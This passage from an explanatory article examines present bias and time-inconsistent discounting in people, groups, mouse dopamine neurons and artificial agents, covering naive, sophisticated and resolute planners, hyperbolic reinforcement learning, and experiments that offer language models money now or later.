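| Patient (δ = 1, β = 1) | Monday | Monday | 10 |
| Impatient (δ = 0.7, β = 1) | Thursday | Thursday | 20 |
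| Naive (δ = 1, β = 0.7) | Tuesday | Thursday | 20 |
| Sophisticated (δ = 1, β = 0.7) | Tuesday | Tuesday | 12 |

The impatient person and the naive one both finish on Thursday with the same effort. They differ in what they planned on Monday, so someone who saw only the finished form couldn't tell them apart.

On the Sunday before, both present-biased people would like to fill in the form on Monday. The naive one expects to, so she sees no reason to commit herself in advance. The sophisticated one expects to wait until Tuesday, so she would agree to a fine for missing Monday. Economists therefore often treat demand for commitment, such as an early deadline or a savings account that locks money away, as a sign of sophistication. The sign is imperfect, though. *Estimating present bias and sophistication over effort and money* (Cerrone, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in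 which making people more aware of their bias could reduce their demand for commitment.

Naivety does much more harm when the horizon is endless. For example, a repair might take 10 units of effort whenever someone does it, with 1 unit of income lost for each day of delay. With β = 0.7, doing it today means a loss of 10, while doing it tomorrow means a loss of 1 + 0.7 × 10 = 8. A naive person postpones it, always intending to do it tomorrow, and without a deadline she never does it. A sophisticated person would accept a delay of three days, which she weighs today as a loss of 9.4, but not four days, which she weighs as 10.1. She knows she won't just do it tomorrow, so she does the repair within three days.

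### Money and effort in the same people

A real test for present bias has to ask the same person to choose twice, once in advance and once when the time comes. *Working over Time* (Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger, 2015) did this with tedious computer work, such as transcribing blurred Greek letters. Participants divided tasks between two dates a week apart, first a week before the earlier date and again on that date. In a companion study, participants divided money between an earlier and a later date.

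When the work was about to start, people moved some of it to the later date. The estimate of β was about 0.89 for effort and 0.97 for money. People whose choices about work showed more present bias were more likely to want a device that would hold them to their first choice. But Sprenger (2015), in *Judging Experimental Evidence on Dynamic Inconsistency*, says that measured inconsistency explained only about 5% of the variation in demand for commitment.

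Cerrone and colleagues separated effort from money in a single three-day experiment. Online participants chose how many jobs to do on each day at wages from 1p to 9p a job, and also predicted what they would choose later. Each extra job needed more transcription than the last. All payments came on the third day, so participants deciding on day 1 would be paid later even for work they did that day, while those deciding on day 3 would work and be paid the same day.

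People chose 14% fewer tasks when the work was for the same day, and predicted a gap of 10%. The estimates of β for effort were between 0.70 and 0.79, while people believed their own β was between 0.80 and 0.88. They were partly sophisticated, expecting some bias but less than they showed. For money, the estimates ran from 0.95 to 1.09 and didn't differ reliably from 1. The average hides differences between people, because about as many leaned towards later money as towards earlier money. The exact figures should be treated with some caution, because the main analysis used only 80 people, who earned about 35p a day from the tasks.

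These experiments may also understate the bias. To give people a reason to make every choice truthfully, researchers usually carry out only one decision, drawn at random. In Cerrone and colleagues' experiment, a choice made on day 3 was one of 15 that might be carried out. Reddinger (2025) had workers divide thirty to fifty minutes of tasks between two weeks, and compared choices made two days before the workday with choices made when work was imminent. Reddinger found far greater present bias when a choice was certain to take effect.

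Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, find the same difference between money and other rewards. In *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, Cheung, Tymula and Wang combined 86 studies. They estimated β for money at 0.938 (95% confidence interval 0.905 to 0.972) after correcting for selective reporting, the tendency to publish some results and not others. For other rewards, they estimated β at 0.750 (95% confidence interval 0.643 to 0.857) and found no sign of selective reporting. Present bias for effort was stronger than for money but weaker than for rewards such as food.

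If δ is 1, a person with β = 0.938 breaks a plan to wait only when waiting adds less than about 7%. With β = 0.75, that threshold rises to about 33%. In the choice between 100 and 110, a person with the average β for money would therefore keep the plan, while a person with the average β for other rewards would break it.

In their published meta-analysis, Imai and colleagues (2021) examined 220 estimates of present bias from 28 articles that used one method, in which people split a budget between two dates. People were present-biased on average, but the estimates varied widely. The type of reward explained more of this variation than any other factor, though it explained less after a correction for selective reporting. In the studies of money, the estimate also depended on how soon the "immediate" payment arrived. Imai and colleagues mention a separate experiment in which a delay of a few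 hours substantially reduced present bias, which suggests that people may not treat a cheque in tomorrow's post as immediate.

### Why money may be the wrong test

The results for money are open to doubt because people can borrow. Suppose someone can borrow at 2% a month and has to choose between 100 today and 110 in a month. She can choose the 110 and borrow 107.84 against it today, which gives her more to spend now than the earlier payment would. She should therefore choose the later payment however impatient or present-biased she is. If people think this way, their answers reflect the interest rate they face rather than their willingness to wait. Choices about when to do an hour of transcription avoid this problem because people can't borrow a finished hour of work.

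Sprenger describes how to check this. People who compare an experiment's interest rate with their own should put the whole budget on one date, whichever pays better. Most participants in his 2012 study with James Andreoni did so, but this isn't decisive, because a person who values each extra pound equally would do the same. He also cites an experiment in which explaining the borrowing argument to participants and telling them about outside interest rates had only a small effect on their choices. Choices over money sometimes predict behaviour such as credit card borrowing, so they may reflect real preferences in some settings.

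Cheung, Tymula and Wang (2022) provide a counterexample in *Present bias for monetary and dietary rewards*. They followed 697 high school students from low-income families in China and found strong present bias for both money and food. The two measures were moderately correlated, and both predicted drinking and school results. Perhaps these students had little chance to save or borrow, so money today was close to consumption today. That would fit the objection, but given this result, one still can't assume that people have no present bias over money.

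Trust is also a problem, because a person may take 100 today out of doubt that the experimenter will pay next month. Sprenger quotes Richard Thaler, who asked in 1981, "Would subjects believe they would get paid in five years?" Sprenger reports that inconsistency over money was quite limited on average when experimenters made early and late payments equally reliable and equally easy to collect. Imai and colleagues think both problems have little effect on the estimates, because many earlier experiments controlled for them well enough.

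Many studies have a more basic weakness, because researchers question people on only one day. They offer a choice between 100 today and 110 tomorrow, and another between 100 on day 30 and 110 on day 31. If someone takes the 100 in the first choice and the 110 in the second, they treat the switch as evidence of inconsistency. But a person whose weights follow the calendar would give the same two answers and still wait for the 110 when day 30 came, as the table of calendar and delay weights showed. Sprenger calls this a critical shortcoming of the literature. He cites a 2009 experiment by Sayman and Onculer, who found only three earlier studies of inconsistency that followed people over time, though others have appeared since.

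Asking people twice can also mislead, because they may change their plans for reasons other than present bias. Someone who planned to work on Tuesday may wake up ill or find the work duller than expected. Cerrone and colleagues note that when a study records only which option people prefer, several accounts of what they learned can explain the same reversal. Measuring how much more people would need to be paid helps to distinguish these explanations.

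### Two consistent people who make an inconsistent couple

A group can be present-biased even if none of its members is. For example, a couple might share everything and choose whichever option has the higher average of their two discounted values. If one has a daily discount factor of 0.5 and the other has a factor of 1, their joint weights for successive days are 1, 0.75, 0.625, 0.5625 and so on, falling towards 0.5.

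Offered 100 today or 110 tomorrow, the couple values the 110 at 82.5 and takes the 100. Offered 100 on day 30 or 110 on day 31, it values them at 50 and 55 and plans to wait. Three days before the 100 is due, it still prefers to wait, by 58.4 to 56.3, but a day later it prefers the 100, by 62.5 to 61.9. The impatient partner prefers the 100 throughout and the patient one prefers the 110, but the couple's preference changes because the impatient partner has more influence over the choice as the dates get closer.

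Matthew Jackson and Leeat Yariv's *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab* (2014) proves that present bias arises whenever a group adds up the discounted values of members with different discount factors. In their experiment, about three quarters of the participants who chose on behalf of such groups showed present bias, and fewer than 2% were time-consistent. Their *Collective Dynamic Choice* (2015) extends the result to other ways of combining preferences. Any method that respects unanimous wishes and lets no single member dictate the outcome must be time-inconsistent.

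The couple could avoid reversals by setting the weights for each date on day 0 and keeping to them. But by day 30 the impatient partner's weight would be less than a billionth of the patient one's, leaving the impatient partner with almost no influence. The stream that is discounted faster usually loses its weight this way in a mixed criterion. If the couple want an equal say on every date, they will sometimes break their plans.

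### Dopamine neurons with different discount factors

Two 2025 studies in *Nature* recorded dopamine neurons in mice and found a mixture of discount factors within individual brains. These neurons respond when a reward, or a cue that predicts one, is better than expected, and many neuroscientists think the response works like the error signal in reinforcement learning. The standard version of that theory uses one discount factor for the whole brain.

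Masset, Tano and colleagues, in *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain*, measured how neurons' responses to a cue weakened as the cue signalled a longer wait. The responses weakened quickly in some neurons and slowly in others. The discount factors they estimated for each neuron in two tasks were correlated, which suggests that the factor is a property of the cell rather than the task. Sousa, Bujalski and colleagues, in *A multidimensional distributional map of future reward in dopamine neurons*, also found cells with different discount factors, as well as cells tuned to different sizes of reward. They could reconstruct when a reward would come and how large it was likely to be from the first 450 milliseconds of the cells' response to a cue.

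A brain that averaged such neurons would discount roughly hyperbolically, as the calculation over all factors from 0 to 1 implies, and it would measure delay anew from each cue, so the neurons are a plausible source of present bias. The evidence is still indirect, because the mice waited for seconds while people break plans over days or weeks, and neither study tested whether a mouse would reverse an earlier choice. A brain with separate estimates for each discount factor could also combine them differently for different decisions. An animal that needed to be patient could rely on the neurons that discount slowly, and if it used a single constant factor, it would have no reason to change its mind.

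## Present bias in artificial agents

A program can abandon its own plans because of how it plans ahead, even if nobody designed it to behave like a person. In *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, Hutter describes an agent that plans in every cycle to collect a reward but never does.

In each cycle, the agent can wait or take a prize. Waiting gives no reward. Taking the prize in cycle k gives a single reward of (k − 1)/k, which is 0 in cycle 1, 1/2 in cycle 2, 2/3 in cycle 3, and ever closer to 1 after that. The agent finds the plan with the highest undiscounted total reward over the current cycle and the next, carries out its first action, and then makes a new plan.

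| Cycle | Take the prize now | Wait, then take it | Wait twice | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | Wait |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.667 | 0 | Wait |
| 3 | 0.667 | 0.75 | 0 | Wait |
| 100 | 0.9900 | 0.9901 | 0 | Wait |

The best plan is always to wait once and then take the prize, so the agent waits forever and earns nothing. A longer window doesn't help, because the agent plans to take the prize in the window's last cycle, which moves one cycle later each time. An agent with a window of a single cycle does take the prize in cycle 2, because taking it earns 0.5 and waiting earns 0 within that window.

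This agent is time-inconsistent but not present-biased. In cycle 1 it gives cycle 3 no weight, and in cycle 2 it gives cycle 3 full weight, so it grows more patient as the dates approach, whereas a present-biased person grows less patient. For example, a naive agent with no window and the quasi-hyperbolic weights β = 0.7 and δ = 1 would collect the prize in cycle 4, because it would get 0.75 immediately and any later reward would count for less than 0.7.

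### Why a single discount factor prevents this

Now give the agent an endless horizon and one discount factor γ between 0 and 1. It should wait in cycle k only if next cycle's prize, after discounting, is worth more than today's:

γ × k/(k + 1) > (k − 1)/k

This simplifies to k² < 1/(1 − γ). The left side grows with every cycle while the right side stays the same, so the agent eventually stops waiting. At γ = 0.9, it takes a prize of 0.75 in cycle 4. At γ = 0.999, it takes 0.969 in cycle 32. At any factor below 0.75, it takes 0.5 in cycle 2. A low factor makes the agent settle for a smaller prize, but it cannot make the agent delay forever, because the plan it makes in cycle 1 is still the best plan when the chosen cycle arrives.

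A program trained this way can still miss the prize if it has learned the values badly, or if the designer removes the discount and the horizon is infinite, since waiting longer is then always better. Neither failure comes from the program repeatedly revising a sound plan.

### How present bias can enter software

Hutter notes that chess programs often search a fixed number of moves ahead, because a full search would be too large, and then estimate how good the final position is. If the estimate is poor, the program may neglect what happens after those moves. Suppose a maintenance program looks three days ahead, makes no such estimate, and has to schedule the repair that the naive person kept postponing, which costs 10 plus 1 for each day of delay. Leaving the repair until after those three days appears to cost only 3, so the program also postpones it every day.

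A designer can also introduce present bias by choosing hyperbolic weights and, at every step, measuring delay from that step. Hutter avoids this by basing each reward's weight on the agent's age at the time of the reward, for example 1/k² in cycle k.

Imitation is a less visible route to present bias. A program that learns to predict what people choose will also learn their preference reversals, if the data contain them. Training a language model with a discount factor of 1 doesn't rule this out, because that factor applies to the model's tokens or turns, whereas a choice between 100 today and 110 tomorrow concerns dates in the text.

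### Three ways to plan when preferences change

When discount weights are not exponential, "the best policy" has no single obvious meaning. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2025) extend the distinction between naive and sophisticated agents to any set of discount weights. They also add a resolute agent, which commits to the plan that looks best at the start.

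One example is a gym membership. Buying it has a reward of −1, exercising at the next step has a reward of −16, and enjoying the benefits one step later has a reward of 30. Instead of buying or exercising, the agent can go home for a reward of 0. It weights immediate rewards by 1, rewards one step away by 1/2, and rewards two steps away by 1/3.

At the start, buying and then exercising is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so it is better than going home. After the purchase, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is better.

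| Agent | What it does | Value at the start | Undiscounted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolute | Buys and exercises | 1 | 13 |
| Naive | Buys and goes home | −1 | −1 |
| Sophisticated | Goes home at once | 0 | 0 |

An agent with a constant discount factor never buys the membership and then wastes it. It buys and exercises if the factor is above about 0.59, and otherwise goes home at once. Skalse and Abate prove that all three definitions reduce to ordinary optimality under exponential discounting.

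An agent that commits to its first plan earns the most here, and software can do this easily by storing the plan. However, the agent may then have to keep track of time. Skalse and Abate show that in tasks certain to end within a fixed number of steps, naive and sophisticated agents can always use a stationary policy, but a resolute agent sometimes can't, because it may reach the same state at different times and need to act differently.

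A sophisticated agent may have more than one consistent prediction of its later choices, each of which is correct if the agent believes it. Hutter's agent could expect to take the prize in any even cycle and wait in any odd one. It would then wait in cycle 1 and take 0.5 in cycle 2, knowing that it would wait in cycle 3. It could equally expect to take the prize in odd cycles from 3 onwards, and would then collect 0.667 in cycle 3.

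### A game against later selves

*Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* (Gan, Hennes and colleagues, 2023) treats sophisticated planning as a game in which each time step is a separate player. Each player chooses one action and has its own constant discount factor. In hyperbolic discounting, by contrast, every player uses the same discount curve, and the discount rate falls as the delay grows.

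Suppose an agent can receive a reward of 100 at step 3 or 110 at step 4. With a discount factor of 0.95 at step 0, it values them at 85.7 and 89.6 and plans to wait for the 110. If its discount factor drops to 0.75 at step 1, it values them at 56.3 and 46.4 and switches to the 100.

A solution to the game is a subgame perfect equilibrium, a set of policies in which no player, at any step and in any state, can do better by changing its own action. Gan and colleagues work through a case with three states in which the player at step 0 has a discount factor of 0.1 and all later players have 0.8. An agent with 0.1 throughout would stay in the starting state, and one with 0.8 throughout would move to the second state. The player at step 0 instead moves to the third state, for an immediate reward of 4 and a reward of 3 at every later step, because if it stayed, the next player would move and earn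 nothing on the following step. With a factor of 0.1, moving to the third state is worth 4 + 0.3/0.9, or about 4.33.

The calculation is short because the later players all have the same discount factor, so we can find their policy first and then work back to step 0. More generally, Gan and colleagues show that if the factors converge to a limit, and no two genuinely different policies tie for best at that limit, there is an equilibrium in which all players after some step use the same stationary policy.

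Finding an equilibrium can be very hard. Even deciding whether a given first action belongs to one is EXPTIME-hard, which means no method can answer every such question in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. A designer who wants a sophisticated agent with changing preferences may therefore have to accept an approximation. With a constant discount factor, finding the best policy takes only polynomial time.

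### Learning many discount factors at once

Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, built a learning agent that acts on hyperbolic values. Q-learning relies on a Bellman equation with the same discount at every step, but the hyperbolic discount changes from step to step. Since a hyperbolic discount curve is an average of exponential ones, they trained one neural network to estimate each action's value under many discount factors. A weighted sum of these estimates approximates the action's hyperbolic value.

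They first tested the method on Pathworld, where the agent's only decision is which path to take. Path i has i² steps and a reward of i at the end. Each episode has a hidden risk of death per step, drawn at random with an average of about 0.05. The chance of surviving t steps is then 1/(1 + 0.05t), so path i is worth i/(1 + 0.05i²).

By this formula, paths 2 and 10 are both worth 1.67. With a single factor of 0.975, their values are 1.81 and 0.80, although that factor correctly identifies a best path. Across all paths, the mean squared error was 0.002 for the combined estimate and at least 0.566 for the single factors.

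The advantage depended on knowing the risk. When the agent assumed an average risk of half the true value, its error rose to 0.814, higher than that of the best single discount factor. When the true risk came from a uniform distribution, the hyperbolic error was 0.235, compared with 0.266 for a discount factor of 0.975. The test couldn't reveal preference reversals because the agent made only one decision. An agent that decides again later should treat its survival so far as evidence that the risk is low, as the coffee stall's owner does with the lease.

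Fedus and colleagues then added the method to Rainbow, a strong program for learning Atari games, and the new agent improved on Rainbow in 14 of 19 games. But a version that learned with many discount factors and acted on only one did nearly as well. The gain therefore seems to come from what the network learns by predicting rewards over several horizons, and not from hyperbolic choices. These predictions worked poorly with Rainbow's way of choosing which past experiences to train on, and the combination harmed results in four of ten games.

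In *Delayed Geometric Discounts*, Jarboui and Akakzia (2022) use discount weights that can rise before they fall, to keep an agent from settling for a small reward nearby. In the simplest case, with two discount factors of 0.9, a reward t steps away has a weight of (t + 1) × 0.9^t, which is 1 now and peaks at 3.87 after eight or nine steps. An agent that restarted these weights at every step would never collect a prize of fixed size, because waiting eight more steps would always look better than taking it now.

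One of their algorithms avoids this by planning a fixed number of steps with changing weights and then switching to an ordinary discounted policy. The other searches for a stationary policy, but its updates aren't guaranteed to improve the policy, so it can get stuck cycling between poor ones. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) continue the work on several horizons and general discounting, and both cite Fedus and colleagues.

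### Offering language models money now or later

Researchers have also given language models the kinds of choices psychologists give people. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) points out that present bias is well documented in people but nobody has fully described it in AI assistants.

*Utility Engineering* (2025) offered models a choice between $1,000 now and 0.5 to 30 times as much some number of months later. The multiple at which a model switches to the later payment gives its discount for that delay. For example, if a model needs $2,000 in a year to give up $1,000 now, it values money received in a year at 1/2 of money received now. The answers of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, fitted a hyperbola closely and an exponential curve less well. Larger models tended to fit a hyperbola better than smaller ones.

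Other studies disagree about how consistent such answers are. Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2025), in *EconEvals*, tested leading models released between May 2024 and November 2025 with single questions about patience. Most of the recent models answered consistently, and 36 variations of the prompt had little effect. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) offered models a choice between smaller payments today and $25, $55 or $85 later, and found that most did not become steadily more willing to wait as the delay shrank or the premium grew. Differences between the models may explain some of the disagreement, since *EconEvals* found that newer models were generally more reliable.

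In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) used a standard 27-question test and fitted the hyperbola 1/(1 + kt) to the answers, with t in days. They found k below 0.005 for language models and about 0.013 for people. At those values, $100 in 30 days is worth at least $87 to a model and about $72 to a person. Reasoning in writing before answering made a 4-billion-parameter model less patient and an 8-billion-parameter model more patient.

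The same researchers tested whether models could take a deadline into account. They offered each model $20,000 in six months or a larger sum in ten years, and specified the deadline by which the outcome would count. When the deadline was one to five years away, only the smaller sum could arrive in time. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the small model they studied most closely, still chose the ten-year sum about half the time, and its choice depended largely on the order of the options. Of 30 models, only leading commercial ones, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose correctly at least 95% of the time. A weak model's answers may therefore be poor evidence of how it values the future.

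None of these results demonstrates a reversal. *Utility Engineering* always offered the smaller sum now, as did the first set of questions in *Sparks of Rationality* and the 27-question test. The deadline test kept the earlier payment at six months. A hyperbolic fit only predicts a reversal. At k = 0.005, a model should take $100 today over $110 in 30 days, because the later sum is worth $95.7 today. If both payments are delayed by a year, they are worth $35.4 and $37.0, and the model should wait for the larger one.

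To test a model for present bias, researchers would have to repeat the question after telling it that the year had passed, just as they would have to ask people again later. A model that used a market interest rate to answer might also be solving a finance problem instead of revealing a preference.

### From answers to actions

A model's answers about money may not predict how it acts as an agent. The most direct recent evidence, which concerns other preferences, comes from *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026). The study gave models 24 personas that differed in their concern for themselves, other people, equality and the environment. It then compared the models' responses on 15 established tests with their behaviour in three games where private and shared interests conflict. The tests didn't consistently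 predict behaviour in the games, but a description fitted to one game helped predict behaviour in the others.

The same may well be true of patience, but these games don't establish that. Rios-Sialer and colleagues list tasks with many turns among their open questions. An agent could also act impatiently for a reason unrelated to how it values the future, such as planning only one step ahead. Abels and colleagues allow for this by estimating the probability that an agent plans this way, along with a discount factor.

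The gym example shows why present bias is easy to confuse with short-sighted planning. Suppose an agent doesn't discount at all but looks only one step ahead in a random 30% of its decisions. It buys the membership 70% of the time and goes home after 30% of those purchases, so it wastes a membership in 21% of attempts. A present-biased agent might do the same, but this agent's preferences never change. To find the cause, one would have to vary how far ahead the agent needs to plan while keeping the rewards and delays the same. Asking it to choose between sums of money paid in different months would not be enough.

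### Working out what a present-biased person wants

An assistant that copies a present-biased person will also make plans and then abandon them. A designer might instead use inverse reinforcement learning to infer the person's rewards from their behaviour, and then have the assistant pursue those rewards patiently. Skalse and Abate prove that behaviour alone generally doesn't contain enough information for this.

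They assume that a person usually chooses the action with the highest value but sometimes makes mistakes, more often when the values are close. An observer can then learn, at best, how much better one action is than another in each state. Different rewards can produce the same differences. The gym shows this for a naive person with the same hyperbolic weights as before:

| Action | Reward if she wants to be fit | Reward if she likes having a membership card |
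|---|---|---|
| Buy | −1 | 1 |
| Exercise | −16 | −1 |
| Enjoy the benefits | 30 | 0 |
| Go home | 0 | 0 |

In both columns, buying is at the start worth 1 more than going home, and after the purchase exercising is worth 1 less than going home. The two people would therefore behave identically and make mistakes equally often. But a patient assistant should get the first person to the gym, for a total of 13, and let the second go home with her card, for a total of 1.

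Skalse and Abate show that in almost any task with a bounded length, for every reward function there is another that produces the same behaviour but has a different best policy at a discount factor of γ, unless γ equals the weight the person puts on the next step relative to the present. For this hyperbola, that weight is 0.5, and even then some tasks remain ambiguous. At 0.5, an assistant should send the would-be athlete home without a membership but buy one for the card collector.

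The result holds even if the observer has unlimited data and knows exactly how the person discounts and plans. It also holds if the person and the assistant both discount exponentially but at different rates. The designer can remove the problem in that case by matching the rates, but not when the person discounts hyperbolically, because no constant rate matches a hyperbola at every delay.

The alternative rewards in the theorem need not be plausible, and an observer may have good reason to think that few people pay for a gym because they like the card. The observer could also tell the person who wants to be fit from the card collector by seeing how each responds to a chance to commit to a gym session one step in advance. The person who wants to be fit would value the session at −16/2 + 30/3 = 2 and accept, while the card collector would value it at −0.5 and refuse. Other pairs of reward functions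 would still fit everything the observer had seen.
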